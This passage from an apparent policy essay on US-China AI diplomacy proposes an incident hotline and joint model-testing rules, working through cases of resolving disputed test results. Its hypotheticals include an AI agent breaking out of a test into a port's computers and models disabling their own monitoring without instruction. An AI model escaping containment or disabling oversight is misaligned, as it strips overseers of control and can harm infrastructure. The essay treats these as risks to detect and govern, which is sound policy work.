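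*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN story about the third and most alarming incident. In the spring, an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. No AI system had escaped or hacked anything, so neither trigger clearly applies. Washington would also have been reluctant to send a warning that revealed which ships it was watching. An AI channel run by civilians could not have fixed this, so the two militaries need their own line. Commanders should also have people check the original evidence before acting on an AI-written report.

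#### What the message should contain

Suppose an American company's agent breaks out of a test and gets into a Chinese port's computers. The first message should identify the affected system, when the activity began, whether it has stopped, the network addresses involved, and whether anyone ordered it. It should leave out the model's weights and the details of how the agent broke in, which the receiver could reuse. A fuller report could follow within 72 hours.

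The receiver should be free to block the addresses, warn other ports and ask for more information. In return for an early warning, it should promise to keep the message private for a short period and not to treat it as an admission of guilt. It would keep its right to defend itself and could use any evidence it found on its own.

A government could abuse this by attacking the port and then blaming a runaway agent. The receiver can partly test this claim. If the sender announces that it will shut the agent down at 14:10 and the intrusion stops then, the sender at least controls the system responsible. That does not prove that the attack was an accident, and other governments would soon stop believing a government that reported the same kind of accident three times.

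Fast-moving incidents are harder to handle. Experts in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* propose a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, but also want nuclear systems to be off limits and people to control any consequential cyberattack. Those limits matter because AI agents could do serious damage before a duty officer finished reporting the incident.

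### When two test results disagree

Suppose the two countries agree to test how often a model disables its monitoring without being told to, and that a result above 10 per cent crosses the yellow line. A Chinese institute tests a Chinese model before its release and reports 6 per cent. The developer then publishes the weights, and an American institute runs the test and gets 13 per cent. Each institute ran 500 separate trials, so the 7-point gap is about 3.8 standard errors and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

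That still does not mean that anyone cheated. The chance of cheating, given such a gap, is

cm / [cm + (1 − c)h]

where c is the chance of cheating before anyone saw the gap, m is the chance that a cheat would produce a gap this large, and h is the chance that honest institutes would. In an invented example, American officials start with c at 5 per cent and put m at 80 per cent. They put h at 20 per cent because honest institutes often use different set-ups. The answer is about 17 per cent, which justifies a question but not an accusation.

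**Query.** The American institute asks privately for the model's hash, the settings, the logs and a sample of scored trials. The Chinese institute has 14 days to answer. A deadline matters because governments can argue for years. The United States complained about a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty on missile defences. While the query is open, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the yellow line, since crossing it only requires more testing.

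The answer may settle the dispute. If the hashes differ, the developer changed the model after the test and may have broken the rule on retesting, but the institute could have reported its result honestly. If the Chinese institute stopped each trial after 50 steps and the Americans allowed 200, the written test was probably too vague.

**Joint retest.** If the answer does not explain the gap, both institutes jointly rerun the same file within 30 days, on a sealed system if they have one. They should use each side's original settings and an agreed set. If the Chinese settings again give about 6 per cent, the institute reported its result correctly and the two sides need to agree on better settings. If those settings now give 13 per cent, the first report was wrong. Suppose an honest institute would fail to reproduce its own result 5 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one 90 per cent. A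 failed retest would then raise the chance that the institute cheated from 17 to about 79 per cent.

**Suspension.** At that point, the American side could stop accepting, for six months, the institute's results on loss of control. It should keep cooperating on fraud and labels, which the dispute does not affect, and above all it should keep the incident channel open. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to notify the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The incident channel should likewise be set up in a separate document from the testing agreement.

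**Withdrawal.** If one side's institute refuses a retest or repeatedly misreports, the other side could leave the testing agreement after six months' written notice. International law allows a state to end or suspend a bilateral treaty over a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Those rules don't cover a political statement, so the governments would have to write withdrawal steps into it.

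The Americans could check the Chinese result only because the developer had published the weights. An agreement should therefore also let each side retest closed models a few times a year, without giving a reason for its choice of model. Otherwise, developers who publish their weights would face nearly all the accusations.

### Chips, copying and elections

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the United States excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment from the September talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. The dialogue has continued so far, even after November's new chip restrictions. But talking requires little of either side, and China might be less patient if it were also opening its models to American testers.

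The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A new tariff war could interrupt the AI work too, which is a reason to give that work a separate office with its own staff. The agreement should also state that chip controls do not breach it. China may dislike that clause, but without it either side could turn a trade dispute into a dispute over AI testing.

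Accusations of model copying could do more direct damage. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models American institutes would most want to test. If Washington imposed sanctions on them, its own testers might need special permission to work with them.

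Testing can also look like copying. A Chinese institute that sends 50,000 difficult prompts to an American model and saves the answers is doing much the same as a company collecting training data. The two sides should register test accounts, cap the number of prompts and ban training on the answers. An American company could still suspect that the answers had reached a Chinese developer, and that suspicion would be hard to disprove.

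Elections threaten an agreement more on the American side. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, which would be hard to get for any deal with China. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can usually end it, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice. Trump can still negotiate after the Republicans' losses in November's midterm elections, but Congress controls the money for testing institutes and could demand conditions. In China, a Communist Party congress due in 2027 could replace He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side of the AI talks.

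The 1979 US-China agreement on science and technology was renewed regularly and lasted through eight American presidencies. It lapsed in August 2024 while officials argued over security, and that December the two governments renewed it for five years with a narrower scope and more safeguards. A testing agreement could also run for a fixed term and let specialists narrow the work when relations are bad. The first term should probably be two years, because a five-year-old AI test would be nearly useless.
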